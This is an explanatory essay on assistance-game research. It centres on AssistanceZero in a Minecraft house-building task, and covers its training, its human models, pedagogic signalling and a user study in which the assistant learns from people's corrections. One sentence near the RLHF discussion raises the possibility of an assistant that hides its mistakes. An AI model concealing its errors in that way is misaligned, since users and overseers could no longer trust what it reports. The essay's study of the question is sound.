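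Next, the search samples a human action from the human-action head and works out the resulting state from the rules of the game. It estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted goals. Because the edit distance is a sum over cells, the search only has to consider the cells that change, not all 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses.

Suppose the goal head gives an empty cell a probability of 0.6 for planks, 0.3 for air and 0.1 for glass. Placing a block earns a point if it matches the plan and loses one otherwise, so placing planks is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 and placing glass is worth 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. Leaving the cell empty is worth 0. The human then breaks a planks block next to this cell, and the network lowers its probability for planks to 0.35. Placing planks is now worth 0.35 − 0.65 = −0.3. If the assistant had already placed them, breaking them would be worth +0.3. A correction can therefore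 change what the assistant does without a special rule for corrections, provided the network has learned what they imply about the goal.

The search also has to estimate the points from the human's action. Suppose that in the same simulated step, before any correction, she places a stone block somewhere else. Her action is evidence about the plan, since people who can see the plan usually place the right block, so the search scores her block using the goal head's prediction after her action. If that prediction is 0.9 for stone, her block is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8. For the assistant's own block, the search uses the prediction from before her action, because the players move at the same time and the assistant couldn't have known what she would do. Using the later prediction would give the same result on average but with more random variation.

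The step is then worth 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0. If it leads to a history the search has not visited, the simulation stops there and the value head estimates the reward still to come. Say it predicts 5 more points. With a discount factor of 0.95, this simulation gives placing the planks a value of 1.0 + 0.95 × 5 = 5.75, which the search includes in its average for that action. After all the simulations, the assistant is most likely to take the action the search chose most often. During training, it picks each action with probability proportional to the number of times the search chose it, raised to the power 1.5.

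Unlike the shortcut that Fern and colleagues' assistants used, this search can count the value of what the assistant will learn, because it adds the simulated human action to the history and the network makes new predictions from it. Suppose the probability of planks is 0.6, and the human's next action has a 0.6 chance of raising it to 0.9 and a 0.4 chance of lowering it to 0.15. An assistant that waits will place the planks only if the probability rises, in which case they are worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Before discounting, waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Placing the planks at once is worth only 0.2 if the assistant never returns to that cell.

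But if the assistant places the planks now and later evidence suggests they are wrong, it can return and break them, which is worth 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7. This adds 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 to the total for acting first, bringing it to 0.48, the same as for waiting. With discounting, acting first is slightly better, at 0.466 against 0.456. In MBAG, the assistant loses one point for placing a wrong block and regains it by removing the block. Breaking a block takes a turn, which matters if the assistant has other work to do, but under this reward it still has much more reason to fix mistakes quickly than to wait for permission. Waiting is better in the off-switch game because nobody can undo a harmful action there.

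Mistakes can be more serious in other assistance tasks. In a grid game in *MindZero* (2026), a helper has to work out which two coloured blocks a person wants to put together. It can't help much if it infers the goal late, but it may incur a large penalty if it commits to the wrong goal early and switches later.

### How the network trains

At first the network's predictions are worthless, and so is a search that relies on them. Repeated rounds of play and training improve both. Laidlaw and colleagues ran 256 games in parallel, with the search choosing the assistant's actions and the human model choosing the human's. After 64 steps of each game, they paused play, added the new data to a store of the most recent 262,144 steps, and trained the network on a sample of 65,536 steps from the store. They then resumed the games with the updated network and repeated this process 500 times, for a total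 of about 8.2 million steps of play.

During training, the algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss with five terms. Two of them use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

| Term | What it penalises | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | KL divergence between the search's choices and the policy head | 1 |
| Value | Squared error between the value head's estimate and the discounted rewards that followed | 0.01 |
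| Goal | Negative logarithm of the probability given to the true plan | 3 |
| Previous prediction | KL divergence between the current goal prediction and the one made during play | rises from 0 to 30 |
| Human action | Negative logarithm of the probability given to the human's actual action | 1 |

The policy term comes from AlphaZero. The search starts from the policy head's output and usually improves on it. The policy head then learns to produce the improved choices directly, which gives the next search a better starting point.

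AssistanceZero differs from PPO most in the goal term. The simulator has the plan, so it can provide the correct contents of every cell as labels at every step, although the assistant never receives these labels while playing. If the plan has planks in a cell, predicting planks with probability 0.6 gives a loss of 0.51, and predicting them with probability 0.35 gives 1.05. The labels are available even if the assistant stands still, and an unlucky guess or a mistake by the human doesn't change them. The network can therefore learn a lot about houses before it can help build one.

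AssistanceZero got more training than the PPO assistant it was compared with. By the settings Laidlaw and colleagues report, the PPO assistant played about 4.9 million steps. AssistanceZero played more, used each step about four times in training, and ran 100 simulations for every decision. Some of its advantage may come from this extra computation, but more training would probably not have helped the PPO policy much, because it had stopped placing blocks.

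### Keeping the goal head from memorising houses

Laidlaw and colleagues found that the goal head tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently. This is partly because the store holds only the last 1,024 steps from each of the 256 games. That is less than one full-length game, so the network may train on only a few hundred houses at a time. It can reduce its loss by recognising one of them from a few blocks and recalling the rest. This doesn't help with a new house, and it makes the network far too confident.

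The fourth term in the loss counteracts this. For each step, the algorithm saves the goal prediction that the network made during play, before it had trained on that step. The term then penalises the network if its new prediction moves too far from the saved one.

If the network predicted planks in a cell with probability 0.6 during play and the plan does have planks there, the goal term alone would push this probability to 1. For that cell in isolation, the two terms balance at about 0.64 with the final weights of 3 and 30. The network can still learn because it starts from the updated prediction the next time it plays through a similar situation, but evidence has to accumulate over many games. The weight on the term that preserves earlier predictions starts at 0 because the early predictions are too poor to be worth preserving.

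Laidlaw and colleagues tested this penalty and the memory by removing them one at a time.

| Version | House completed | Human actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.5% | 154 | 25.2% |
| No penalty for moving from earlier predictions | 76.8% | 167 | 18.1% |
| No memory | 69.0% | 192 | −0.6% |

The margins of error on the assistant's share are about ±5 percentage points. The penalty probably helps, but its effect could be small. Memory is clearly essential for AssistanceZero, even though PPO did slightly better without it. A likely reason is that the goal term directly trains the network to remember what is useful, while PPO has to learn this from a noisy reward.

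The experiments did not include a version of AssistanceZero without the human-action head or one trained without search, so they don't show how much of the improvement over PPO comes from predicting the goal and how much from planning with the predictions.

### Separate predictions for every cell

The goal head predicts each cell separately, so its predictions leave out how the cells depend on each other. *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) explains the problem with two forecasters and a coin. One thinks each toss has a 2/3 chance of heads, whatever happened before. The other thinks the coin always lands the same way, with a 2/3 chance that it is always heads. Both give a 1/3 chance of tails on any single toss, but for ten tails in a row, the first gives a chance of 1 in 59,049 and the second 1 in 3.

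Predictions that are perfect one at a time can therefore lead to very poor decisions when those decisions depend on several things at once. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) proves that, in the worst case, the decisions are no better than random guesses. In MBAG, the problem arises when the assistant has to judge a whole plan, but not when it values a single block, because that value depends only on the prediction for the block's cell.

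Suppose the assistant is considering a wall of 100 blocks, and the goal head gives each block a 0.6 probability of being right. The expected reward is 100 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 20 points. If the blocks are independent, some will be wrong, but the wall as a whole will almost certainly earn points, so letting the human veto it in advance would save less than 0.1 points on average. Now suppose she wants either the entire wall or none of it. The wall is then worth +100 with probability 0.6 and −100 with probability 0.4, and her veto saves 0.4 × 100 = 40 points on average. The goal head's output is the same in both cases, but deferring to her is hundreds of times more valuable in the second.

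The network can still represent some of these connections in how it updates its predictions. If one correction lowers the probability of planks in a whole row of cells, the network has learned that those cells are related. But the goal head's current output doesn't contain this information, which appears only when the human acts or the search simulates her acting.

A different kind of goal head could represent the connections directly. Laidlaw and colleagues compare their approach to *Learned Belief Search*, which Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) developed and tested on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards. Its network predicts hidden information piece by piece, with each prediction depending on the ones before it. The search achieved 55% to 91% of the benefit of an exact search, with 36 to 5 times less computation. A goal head of this kind could first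 guess whether the wall exists and then fill in its blocks accordingly, but it would need to make many predictions in sequence, while AssistanceZero makes them all at once.

### Acting without the search

The assistant performed just as well when Laidlaw and colleagues turned off search during tests and let the policy head choose every action. It built 27.3% of the house without search and 27.0% with it, and the human model needed 158 actions in both cases. AssistanceZero's advantage over PPO therefore doesn't come from searching during play. By the time of the tests, the policy head had learned to make the choices that the search would have made.

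This division of labour is an established option in reinforcement learning. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) describes how an agent can use planning to produce training targets for its policy, with or without also planning when it acts. It is also convenient in practice. The instructions for the Minecraft code suggest that people without a graphics processor set the number of simulations to 1, which makes the assistant sample its actions directly from the policy head.

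The test compared the policy head with a search of only 20 simulations per move, about as many as the graphics card used could run in real time. That is very shallow for a game with so many actions, and a deeper search might have helped.

The test houses were new, but they came from the same collection as the training houses, and the human model was the one the assistant had trained with. *On the role of planning* notes that agents which plan only in the background tend to be brittle when they meet something unlike their training. Unlike the machine in the off-switch game, the assistant without search doesn't calculate the value of its options when it chooses. It also doesn't directly use the goal head's probabilities. It repeats the kinds of choices that the search made in training, and none of those were about an off switch, because MBAG doesn't have one.

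## Which model of the human should the assistant be trained with?

An assistant can learn about the hidden goal only by interpreting what the human does, and its interpretation depends on its model of the human. AssistanceZero learns this model from the simulated human it trains with. If the simulated human always finishes the walls before starting the roof, the assistant will probably treat the first roof block as a sign that the walls are complete. It will then misread a real person who starts the roof early, and more training with the same simulated human would make it more confident in the mistake. An assistant's conclusion when someone reaches for an off switch also depends on its human model.

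Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how errors in the human model affect the inferred goal. They compared the goal parameters θ̃ that a learner infers using its assumed human model π̃ with the parameters θ* it would infer if it knew the person's true policy π*. In the worst case, a tiny difference between the two policies leads to a huge error in the goal. But their proof of this alters the person's behaviour at exactly the actions that appear in the data, which is unlikely to happen by accident. If both policies depend smoothly enough on the goal, the expected error has a limit:

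E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[ D_KL(π* ‖ π̃) ]

The right-hand side contains the KL divergence of the assumed policy from the true one, averaged over the states the person visits. Halving the error in the human model halves the limit on the error in the goal. The constant c comes from the smoothness condition, called strong log-concavity. Roughly, the condition requires that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never causes them to switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues describe a simple navigation task that violates this condition. But in their experiments with simulated biases and human data, small errors in the human model did not cause large errors in the inferred reward.

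Irrational behaviour is less of a problem if the assistant has the right model of the irrationality. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrongly assuming people to be noisily rational harmed inference far more than the differences between biases did. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because she can't see a more distant one. A robot that models her as a far-sighted planner concludes that the distant reward can't be much better. If it modelled her as short-sighted, it would infer nothing about the distant reward from her choice.

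### Eight models of a Minecraft player

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models for MBAG. They used reinforcement learning to train two of these to build houses alone, with access to the plan. One used PPO with a bonus for randomness, which approximates a common assumption that the probability of a person choosing an action rises exponentially with how good the action is. The other used AlphaZero.

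Three more human models came from behaviour cloning, which trains a network to predict a person's next action. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building 18 houses, with the plan shown as a transparent blueprint. In half of the games, the person built alone. In the other half, an experienced Minecraft player who could not see the plan acted as the assistant. The two could see each other's actions but had no other way to communicate. One model learned from the solo games, one from the assisted games, and one from both.

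Eighteen games are very little data for a neural network, so Laidlaw and colleagues randomly swapped the block types in the training examples, making the same swaps in the plan and the person's actions. They also gave the network a memory and included its own previous action in its input. These additions depart from the formal definition of the game, in which the human's policy depends only on the current state and the goal, but they improve the network's predictions of people. They also allow one network to imitate several kinds of people, because their earlier moves indicate whether they are, for example, fast or slow builders.

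The last three models use piKL, which adds a search to each clone. The table shows the two reward-maximising models and, for the others, the versions trained on all 18 games. Cross entropy is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to what the person did, so lower is better. The other rows show how much of the house each model completed when building alone.

| | PPO | AlphaZero | Behaviour cloning | piKL | Real people |
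|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross entropy, solo games | 12.23 | 6.85 | 1.89 | 1.98 | – |
| Cross entropy, assisted games | 12.24 | 6.52 | 1.99 | 2.20 | – |
| Built after 3 minutes | 79% | 82% | 9% | 26% | 25% |
| Built after 5 minutes | 96% | 97% | 17% | 44% | 42% |
| Built after 10 minutes | 99% | 100% | 41% | 75% | 80% |
| Built after 20 minutes | 100% | 100% | 71% | 91% | 95% |

With natural logarithms, a cross entropy of 1.89 means that the clone typically gave the person's action a probability of about 15%. AlphaZero typically gave it about 1 in 940, and PPO about 1 in 200,000. PPO's predictions are worse than a uniform guess among the game's actions, of which there are a little over 20,000. Both models probably predict people poorly because a house can be built in many equally good orders. A network trained to maximise reward can converge on one order and give almost no probability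 to the actions of a person who starts at a different corner. AlphaZero and PPO also build much faster than people do.

The clones have the opposite problem. They predict single actions well, but after ten minutes they had built only half as much as real people. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute this to accumulating errors. A small mistake puts the clone in a situation that never occurs in the recordings, where its next prediction is worse, and so on.

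### Adding search to imitation

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced piKL to deal with a similar weakness in board games, where networks that imitate experts play worse than the experts. It uses the same kind of tree search as AlphaZero, but a policy cloned from people takes the place of the learned policy head. The search then approximately finds the policy π that maximises

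Σ π(a) · Q(a) − λ · D_KL(τ ‖ π)

where τ is the cloned policy, Q(a) is the estimated value of action a, and λ sets the penalty for moving away from the clone. Suppose the clone places a correct block with probability 0.3 and otherwise wanders about, and that the block is worth 1 point and wandering 0. With λ = 10, the probability of placing the block barely changes, from 0.30 to 0.32. It rises to 0.55 with λ = 1 and to 0.93 with λ = 0.1. In practice, the constant c in the search formula controls the strength of this penalty.

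In chess, adding a moderate amount of search to a network trained to imitate people made it both stronger and better at predicting human moves. A network trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 predicted 53.2% of moves by players at that level without search and 54.3% with it. At some settings, the version with search won more than 90% of its games against the network alone and still predicted people better. Jacob and colleagues suggest that strong players plan ahead, so a model that plans captures part of their play that imitation alone misses.

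In Minecraft, search made the model's speed realistic but its predictions slightly worse. With c at 10, piKL completed 60% of the house in five minutes, compared with 42% for real people, and its cross entropy rose to 2.28. With c at 50, the cross entropy fell to 1.91, but the model completed only 36%. Laidlaw and colleagues chose 30 as a compromise. Unlike the chess version, their search had no network to estimate rewards beyond the steps it simulated. This may be one reason it did not improve prediction.

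### Which human model trains the best assistant?

Laidlaw and colleagues then used AssistanceZero to train one assistant with each of the eight human models and tested every assistant with all eight, for 100 games per pair. Assistants trained with the PPO and AlphaZero humans did worst. Those trained with piKL humans did best, both in how much of the house the pair completed and in how much work the assistant saved the human. To train the assistant they later tested with real people, Laidlaw and colleagues chose the piKL model that was based on all 18 games.

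This is good evidence against training an assistant only with ideal reward maximisers, but weaker evidence for piKL. Six of the eight simulated humans came from the same 18 recordings, which favours assistants trained with similar models. Only one of the eight assistants played with real people, so the experiments don't show whether those people would have noticed a difference between piKL and simple cloning.

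The human model that best predicted human actions did not produce the best assistant. Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, found a similar mismatch in two other tasks. They trained simulated robots to drive on a motorway among eight kinds of simulated drivers and to take objects from six kinds of simulated givers. They then tested each robot with simulated humans fitted to separate data. None of the usual measures of similarity to human behaviour reliably identified which human model would produce the best robot. In the handover task, the model that scored best on one standard measure, the Fréchet distance, produced the worst of the six robots in every configuration they tried.

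Training with some driver models that had crash rates of 45% to 63% produced better driving policies than training with models that drove realistically. Practice with difficult drivers may make a robot more robust. But training with drivers who accelerated at random and crashed more than 90% of the time produced poor policies.

The robots in these experiments knew their reward function, so they did not have to infer a person's goal. An unrealistic human model could do more harm in an assistance game, where the assistant would learn false connections between actions and goals. Still, the results of Jiang and colleagues are a reason to judge human models not only by how well they predict human behavior, but also by how well the assistants trained with them perform, preferably in tests with real people.

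A single model may also represent too narrow a range of people. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) used piKL for Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and varied λ to imitate players of different skill. It then trained a partner to play well with all of them. Every simulated player stayed close to the same cloned policy, which kept them from drifting away from human conventions. Laidlaw and colleagues used one setting of c for everyone and relied on the clone's memory to capture differences in skill. For conversation, they propose prompting a language model to play the user, which could simulate a wider range of people.

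### When the robot assumes the human acts alone

The piKL human in MBAG assumes during search that the other player will do nothing, so it never plans an action to tell the assistant something, although the clone may have picked up such habits from the recordings. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a human who acts as well as possible on her own may not be the best partner in an assistance game. In response, *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) proposes a solution based on cognitive models of teaching, in which the human chooses actions partly for what they convey and the robot interprets them accordingly. This solution is usually too slow to compute while the robot is working. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac identify a class of games in which it is easy to compute, and show what goes wrong if the robot ignores teaching.

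Their ceiling on what a robot can learn applies when one action is among the best for two different goals. Suppose the true goal has k equally good moves and the other goal has m, with k no larger than m. A perfectly rational human who acts as if alone chooses the shared move with probability 1/k under the true goal and 1/m under the other. A robot that starts with probability b for the true goal therefore ends with

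m·b / (m·b + k·(1 − b))

This is always less than 1, and assuming the human is more rational can't raise it any further. If both goals have exactly the same best moves, k equals m and the robot learns nothing.

In the block-building example, k is 1 for goal A and m is 2 for goal B, which gives the earlier formula, 2b/(1 + b). A robot that starts at 0.25 for A therefore stops at 0.4. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1, so the robot always builds B.

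| Human's block | Robot's block | Reward if the goal is A | Reward if the goal is B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | Side | 2 | 0 |
| Side | Top | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Side | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Top | −2 | 0 |

The ceiling is so damaging here because the human places only one block before the robot finishes the shape. If she could make a second move that was also twice as likely under A, the robot's belief in A would rise from 0.4 to 0.57 and it would favour A. A house in MBAG takes hundreds of actions, and the human can break blocks that the assistant gets wrong, so the assistant can gather a lot of evidence even if each action provides little.

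### Reading an action as a signal

To get past the ceiling, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot reasons about how a person would act if she expected a robot to learn from her. It builds up this picture in four levels, of which only the last is the robot that actually plays:

- H0 is a human who acts as if alone.
- R1 is a robot that assumes the human is H0. It updates its belief by Bayes' rule and usually, but not always, chooses the better response.
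- H2 is a human who predicts how R1 would respond to each of her possible moves and chooses the move with the best joint result.
- R3 is a robot that assumes the human is H2.

Take the robot that starts at 0.25 for goal A. If the human places a block at the side, R1's belief in A becomes 0.4. It values another side block at 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 and a top block at 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. R1 chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βᴿ · value), where a larger βᴿ means fewer mistakes. With βᴿ = 1, it places the side block 40% of the time. If the human places her block on top, R1 is certain that the goal is B and adds the side block 88% of the time. H2 can now work out what each move is worth to her:

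| Human's move | If she wants A | If she wants B |
|---|---|---|
| Side | 2 × 0.40 = 0.80 | 2 × 0.60 = 1.20 |
| Top | −2 × 0.12 = −0.24 | 2 × 0.88 = 1.76 |

She should start at the side if she wants A and on top if she wants B. If she were building B alone, the two moves would be equally good, but expecting a robot to respond gives her a reason to start on top. R3 accounts for this, so it interprets a side block as A and a top block as B, and it completes the right shape from any starting belief strictly between 0 and 1.

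This convention depends on R1 making mistakes. If R1 always chose its better option, it would build B after either move, so H2 would have no reason to prefer either move and R3 could learn nothing from her choice. Her advantage from signalling shrinks exponentially as R1's mistakes become rarer, and is only about 0.0007 points at βᴿ = 20. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's main results assume a perfectly rational human, who acts on even the smallest advantage.

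R3 can also allow for a less rational human by giving her a parameter βᴴ of the same kind. With βᴿ = 1, R3's belief in A after a side block is about 0.40 for βᴴ = 1, 0.55 for βᴴ = 2 and 0.86 for βᴴ = 5. When βᴴ = 1, interpreting the action as a signal gives a belief almost equal to the old ceiling.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that R3 and H2 are an optimal pair, in the limit of perfect rationality, if the game meets two conditions. First, each goal must have best signalling moves that it shares with no other goal. Second, each of these moves must also be one that a team would make if both players knew the goal from the start. The robot then knows the goal after one move, and signalling it loses the team no reward, so the pair does as well as a fully informed team. No pair can do better. Their algorithm, Pragmatic-Pedagogic Best Response (PPBR), checks both conditions and returns the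 signals. Its running time is proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions available to each player.

The theorem is exact but covers few games. The paperclip example does not qualify, because the human gives up 0.04 points to show that she is nearly indifferent. MBAG doesn't qualify either, because every goal needs its own move, and MBAG has about 10⁴⁰⁰ goals but only some 20,000 moves. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave to future work the games in which one move narrows down the goals without identifying a single one. They tested PPBR only in the block example and without human participants, so we don't yet know whether people would use these signals.

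### What if people don't signal?

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) had already argued that interpreting a person's actions as signals is risky. It calls a person literal if she simply pursues her goal, and pedagogic if she also tries to teach it to the robot. Suppose a robot wants to know whether it may walk on the grass. A pedagogic person who knows that grass is allowed would walk on it to show this, while a literal person might take the path. If she did, a robot that expects to be taught would wrongly conclude that the grass is forbidden.

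They proved that one kind of mistake is never worse than the other. Let U be the shared payoff, and label the literal human and robot 0 and the pedagogic ones 1. Then in any game with a shared payoff:

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The first inequality holds because R₁ is the best response to H₁. The second holds because a teacher does at least as well with the literal robot as someone who isn't teaching. The third holds because R₀ is the best response to H₀. Taking a teacher literally therefore never gives a lower payoff than treating someone who isn't teaching as a teacher.

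Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on recordings of 60 people moving through small grids. Each of the three tile colours could be safe or carry a 2-point penalty, which gave the robot eight possible reward functions to choose from. In one condition, the researchers asked participants only to score points. In the other, they told participants that a learner would see their route and that the learner's points would be added to their own as a bonus.

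As the theory predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. But even when people were trying to teach, the literal robot guessed slightly more accurately than the pedagogic robot, although the difference was not statistically significant. The pedagogic robot had done better with simulated teachers who behaved exactly as the model assumed.

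One reason is that the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of the people asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The literal robot was still not ahead, so real people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

Giving the pedagogic robot a human model that predicted people better did not help. Milli and Dragan show with a small example that better prediction can make inference worse. Of three people with goal A, two send the signal "left" and one sends "middle". Of six people with goal B, two send "middle" and four send "right". A model that matches these frequencies exactly gives "middle" a probability of 1/3 under either goal, so a robot that starts with the two goals equally likely learns nothing from that signal. Another model wrongly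 gives "middle" a probability of 2/3 under B. It predicts the signals less well, but it leads the robot to guess B after "middle", which is right two times out of three.

The second model does better only because its error offsets the robot's mistaken assumption that both goals are equally common. If the robot started with the correct probabilities, the accurate model would do at least as well. But an assistant for real people will usually have several such errors at once, and cross entropy alone can't show how they combine.

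Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that however accurate its human model is, a robot that looks for signals responds more to what people do and so gives them more control over the result. Their block example shows what this control costs. At a starting belief of 0.25 for goal A, and with robots that always choose their better option, the average rewards are:

| | Human acts as if alone | Human signals |
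|---|---|---|
| Robot takes actions literally (R1) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Robot looks for signals (R3) | 1.25 | 2 |

R3 does better than R1 on average if more than a third of people signal, but if only 1% of people wanted A, about 98% would have to signal. R3 builds A for everyone who wants it, whereas R1 never does. Even people who act as if alone get A from R3, because those who want A always start at the side. But people who want B and don't know the convention also start at the side half of the time, and R3 then builds A for them.

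So the reply is right about control, as long as people know how the robot will interpret them. Milli and Dragan suggest that simpler robots may be better because people find them easier to teach. Cloning is another option, because a cloned model signals about as much as the people in the recordings did. When tested on assisted MBAG games, the clone trained on assisted games had a cross entropy of 2.06, compared with 2.15 for the clone trained on solo games, so people seem to have behaved slightly differently when they had help. But their helper was an experienced human player, and they may signal differently to a machine whose habits they don't yet know.

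## Does the trained assistant help real people, and does it respond to correction?

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their assistant with simulated players and then with 16 real ones. It reduced the work both groups had to do, and the real players rated it well above an assistant trained by imitation but below a human expert. Participants also said it learned well from corrections, although the study did not measure how often this happened.

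### Three ways to train a helper

For comparison, Laidlaw and colleagues trained two other assistants using methods that developers use for existing AI products. The first, which they call the pretrained assistant, works like autocomplete. GitHub Copilot, for example, suggests code using a model trained on a huge collection of existing programs. To produce similar data for Minecraft, Laidlaw and colleagues had one of their cloned human models build houses in 10,000 simulated games. They then trained a network to predict the builder's next action from recordings of these games with the plans removed.

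The assistant does what it expects the human to do, but only when it is fairly sure. Before acting, it raises each predicted probability to the power 1/0.3 and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose it predicts that the human will wait with probability 0.3 and place each of ten possible blocks with probability 0.07. If it followed these probabilities directly, it would place a block 70% of the time. After the adjustment, it waits 93% of the time, because each block is much less likely than waiting.

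The second assistant starts from the pretrained network and learns to imitate the helper in the nine recorded games in which an experienced player helped someone build. This step is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers usually prepare a chatbot for RLHF the same way, using answers written by people as the examples. Laidlaw and colleagues tried 540 combinations of training settings and kept the one whose assistant built the largest share of the house.

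They then tested all three assistants with the piKL human model.

| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 ± 0.8% | 245 ± 4 | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8 ± 0.7% | 240 ± 4 | 2.3 ± 0.5% |
| Fine-tuned on an expert | 90.4 ± 0.7% | 241 ± 4 | 2.9 ± 0.3% |
| Assistance game | 92.6 ± 2.4% | 179 ± 11 | 26.0 ± 3.3% |

The assistance-game policy saved the human model 66 actions, or 27% of its work. The other two policies saved it four or five actions, which is about the margin of error. All the pairs finished roughly the same amount of the house.

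Laidlaw and colleagues describe running 1,000 games with each assistant, but the ± ranges for the assistance-game policy are oddly wide, more typical of about 100 games. They also don't define the ± ranges. Neither point affects the conclusion, because the difference in human actions is so large.

A more important concern is that the assistance-game policy had trained with the same piKL human model used in this test, while the other two policies had not. The earlier experiment that paired every assistant with every human model helps address this. Laidlaw and colleagues found that, with the six human models based on imitation, this assistant reduced the human's actions by 10% to 27%. The reductions were smallest with the plain clones, which build more slowly than people.

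With the assistant, one of the two human models trained only to maximise reward needed 352 actions instead of 519, but the other needed 450 instead of 389. Neither model acts much like a person, so the assistant probably misinterpreted the second one's actions often enough to create extra work.

### The missing comparison with RLHF

Laidlaw and colleagues present assistance games as an alternative to RLHF, but they did not train an RLHF assistant. One reason they give is that RLHF usually deals with a single agent, while MBAG has a second player who also acts. Another is that raters normally compare two versions of one response, which in MBAG would mean comparing single actions. More than half of an assistant's actions are usually movements, so a rater would have little basis for deciding whether a step left was more helpful than a step up. They also say that in language models, SFT alone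 often performs almost as well as RLHF.

The last reason is less convincing in Minecraft. A language model learns from a huge amount of human writing before fine-tuning, so a few good examples can help a lot. The Minecraft assistant had trained only on simulated games played by a clone, which had itself learned from 18 recordings. Its weak performance after fine-tuning on nine games is therefore poor evidence of how well RLHF could do.

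The comparison also changes several things at once. The assistance-game policy practised for millions of steps and learned from the true plan of every house, while the fine-tuned assistant copied one expert and never received a reward. Its failure shows that a little imitation is not enough, but it does not show that an assistant must be trained on an assistance game to be useful. A reward function fitted to raters' comparisons of recordings of whole games, instead of single actions, might also produce a helpful assistant.

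An RLHF baseline could have been misleading, because developers often use PPO for the reinforcement learning step, and PPO had failed in MBAG even with the exact reward. A poor result might therefore have reflected PPO's difficulties with the game, not a problem with human ratings. PPO might have done better in RLHF, though, because it would have started from the fine-tuned assistant instead of an untrained one. Without the experiment, we don't know whether RLHF would have produced an assistant that was less useful in Minecraft, or one that hid its mistakes.

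### Sixteen people, five houses each

In the human study, each of the 16 participants received a different house from the test set and built it five times. After a practice build, they built it once alone, once with the fine-tuned assistant, once with the AssistanceZero assistant and once with a human expert, in an order that varied between participants. Participants could display the plan as a translucent blueprint, but none of the helpers could see the blueprint or had seen the house before.

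People get faster when they build the same house repeatedly, so a helper that always came last would look better than it was. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore used a Latin square, a design in which every condition comes first, second, third and last equally often. The study was also single-blind, so they told participants nothing about the helpers, not even whether the three were different.

After each round, participants rated the helper's overall helpfulness from 1 to 5. The ranges are 90% confidence intervals.

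| Helper | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned assistant | 1.7 ± 0.3 |
| AssistanceZero assistant | 3.1 ± 0.4 |
| Human expert | 4.0 ± 0.5 |

Laidlaw and colleagues call their assistant "nearly as helpful" as the expert in one place and describe a "sizeable gap" in another. The second description fits the ratings better, since their assistant's rating is about 60% of the way from the fine-tuned assistant's to the expert's.

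Laidlaw and colleagues also counted the blocks each participant placed or broke and divided this by the same participant's count when building alone. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone (p < 0.05 in a one-sided test for a reduction). The paper plots the size of the reduction but doesn't state it as a number. The measure is fair in that it includes any blocks people had to place or break because of the assistant's mistakes.

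Fewer actions don't necessarily mean less time, however, because someone who has to watch an assistant may place fewer blocks and still finish later. *MindZero* measures a helper by how much sooner the person completes the task. It would have been useful for the Minecraft study to measure time too, especially since participants could see when the assistant was slowing them down.

The study is small but valuable. The assistant had trained only with a simulated human, based on recordings of five people, yet it helped a different group of people build houses it had never seen. The conditions were favourable, however, because participants had practised building the house, could look at the plan at any time, and had no reason to change their minds about it. People who ask for help with an essay or a program often discover what they want along the way, which neither the study nor an assistance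 game with a fixed θ captures.

### What the assistant learns from a broken block

Laidlaw and colleagues published a short video of the assistant responding to a correction. The assistant has built the stone walls of a house one block too tall. The human breaks one of the extra blocks, and the assistant helps remove the rest. Participants commented that they were impressed that the assistant would break several wrong blocks after they had broken one or two.

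The assistant does this without any rule about obedience, because a broken block is evidence about the plan. Suppose it has just added a top row of ten blocks to a wall, and the plan could include the whole row, none of it, or all but one particular block. The human then breaks that block.

Say the assistant's human model gives her a 1% chance of breaking a given block at any step if the block belongs there, since people sometimes slip. If the whole row is wrong, the chance is 5% for each block, because she could start with any of them. If only one block is wrong, the chance that she breaks it is 10%. Bayes' rule then gives these probabilities:

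| | Before | After she breaks one block | After she breaks another |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole row belongs | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| None of the row belongs | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| All but the first broken block belong | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| Value of breaking one more block | −0.60 | −0.26 | +0.49 |

The last row uses the game's usual reward of +1 or −1 per block. After the first break, the assistant should leave the other blocks alone, because the human may only want a gap. The second break makes that unlikely, so the assistant should then remove the remaining eight blocks. If it had started with probabilities of 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05, one break would have been enough to justify removing the rest.

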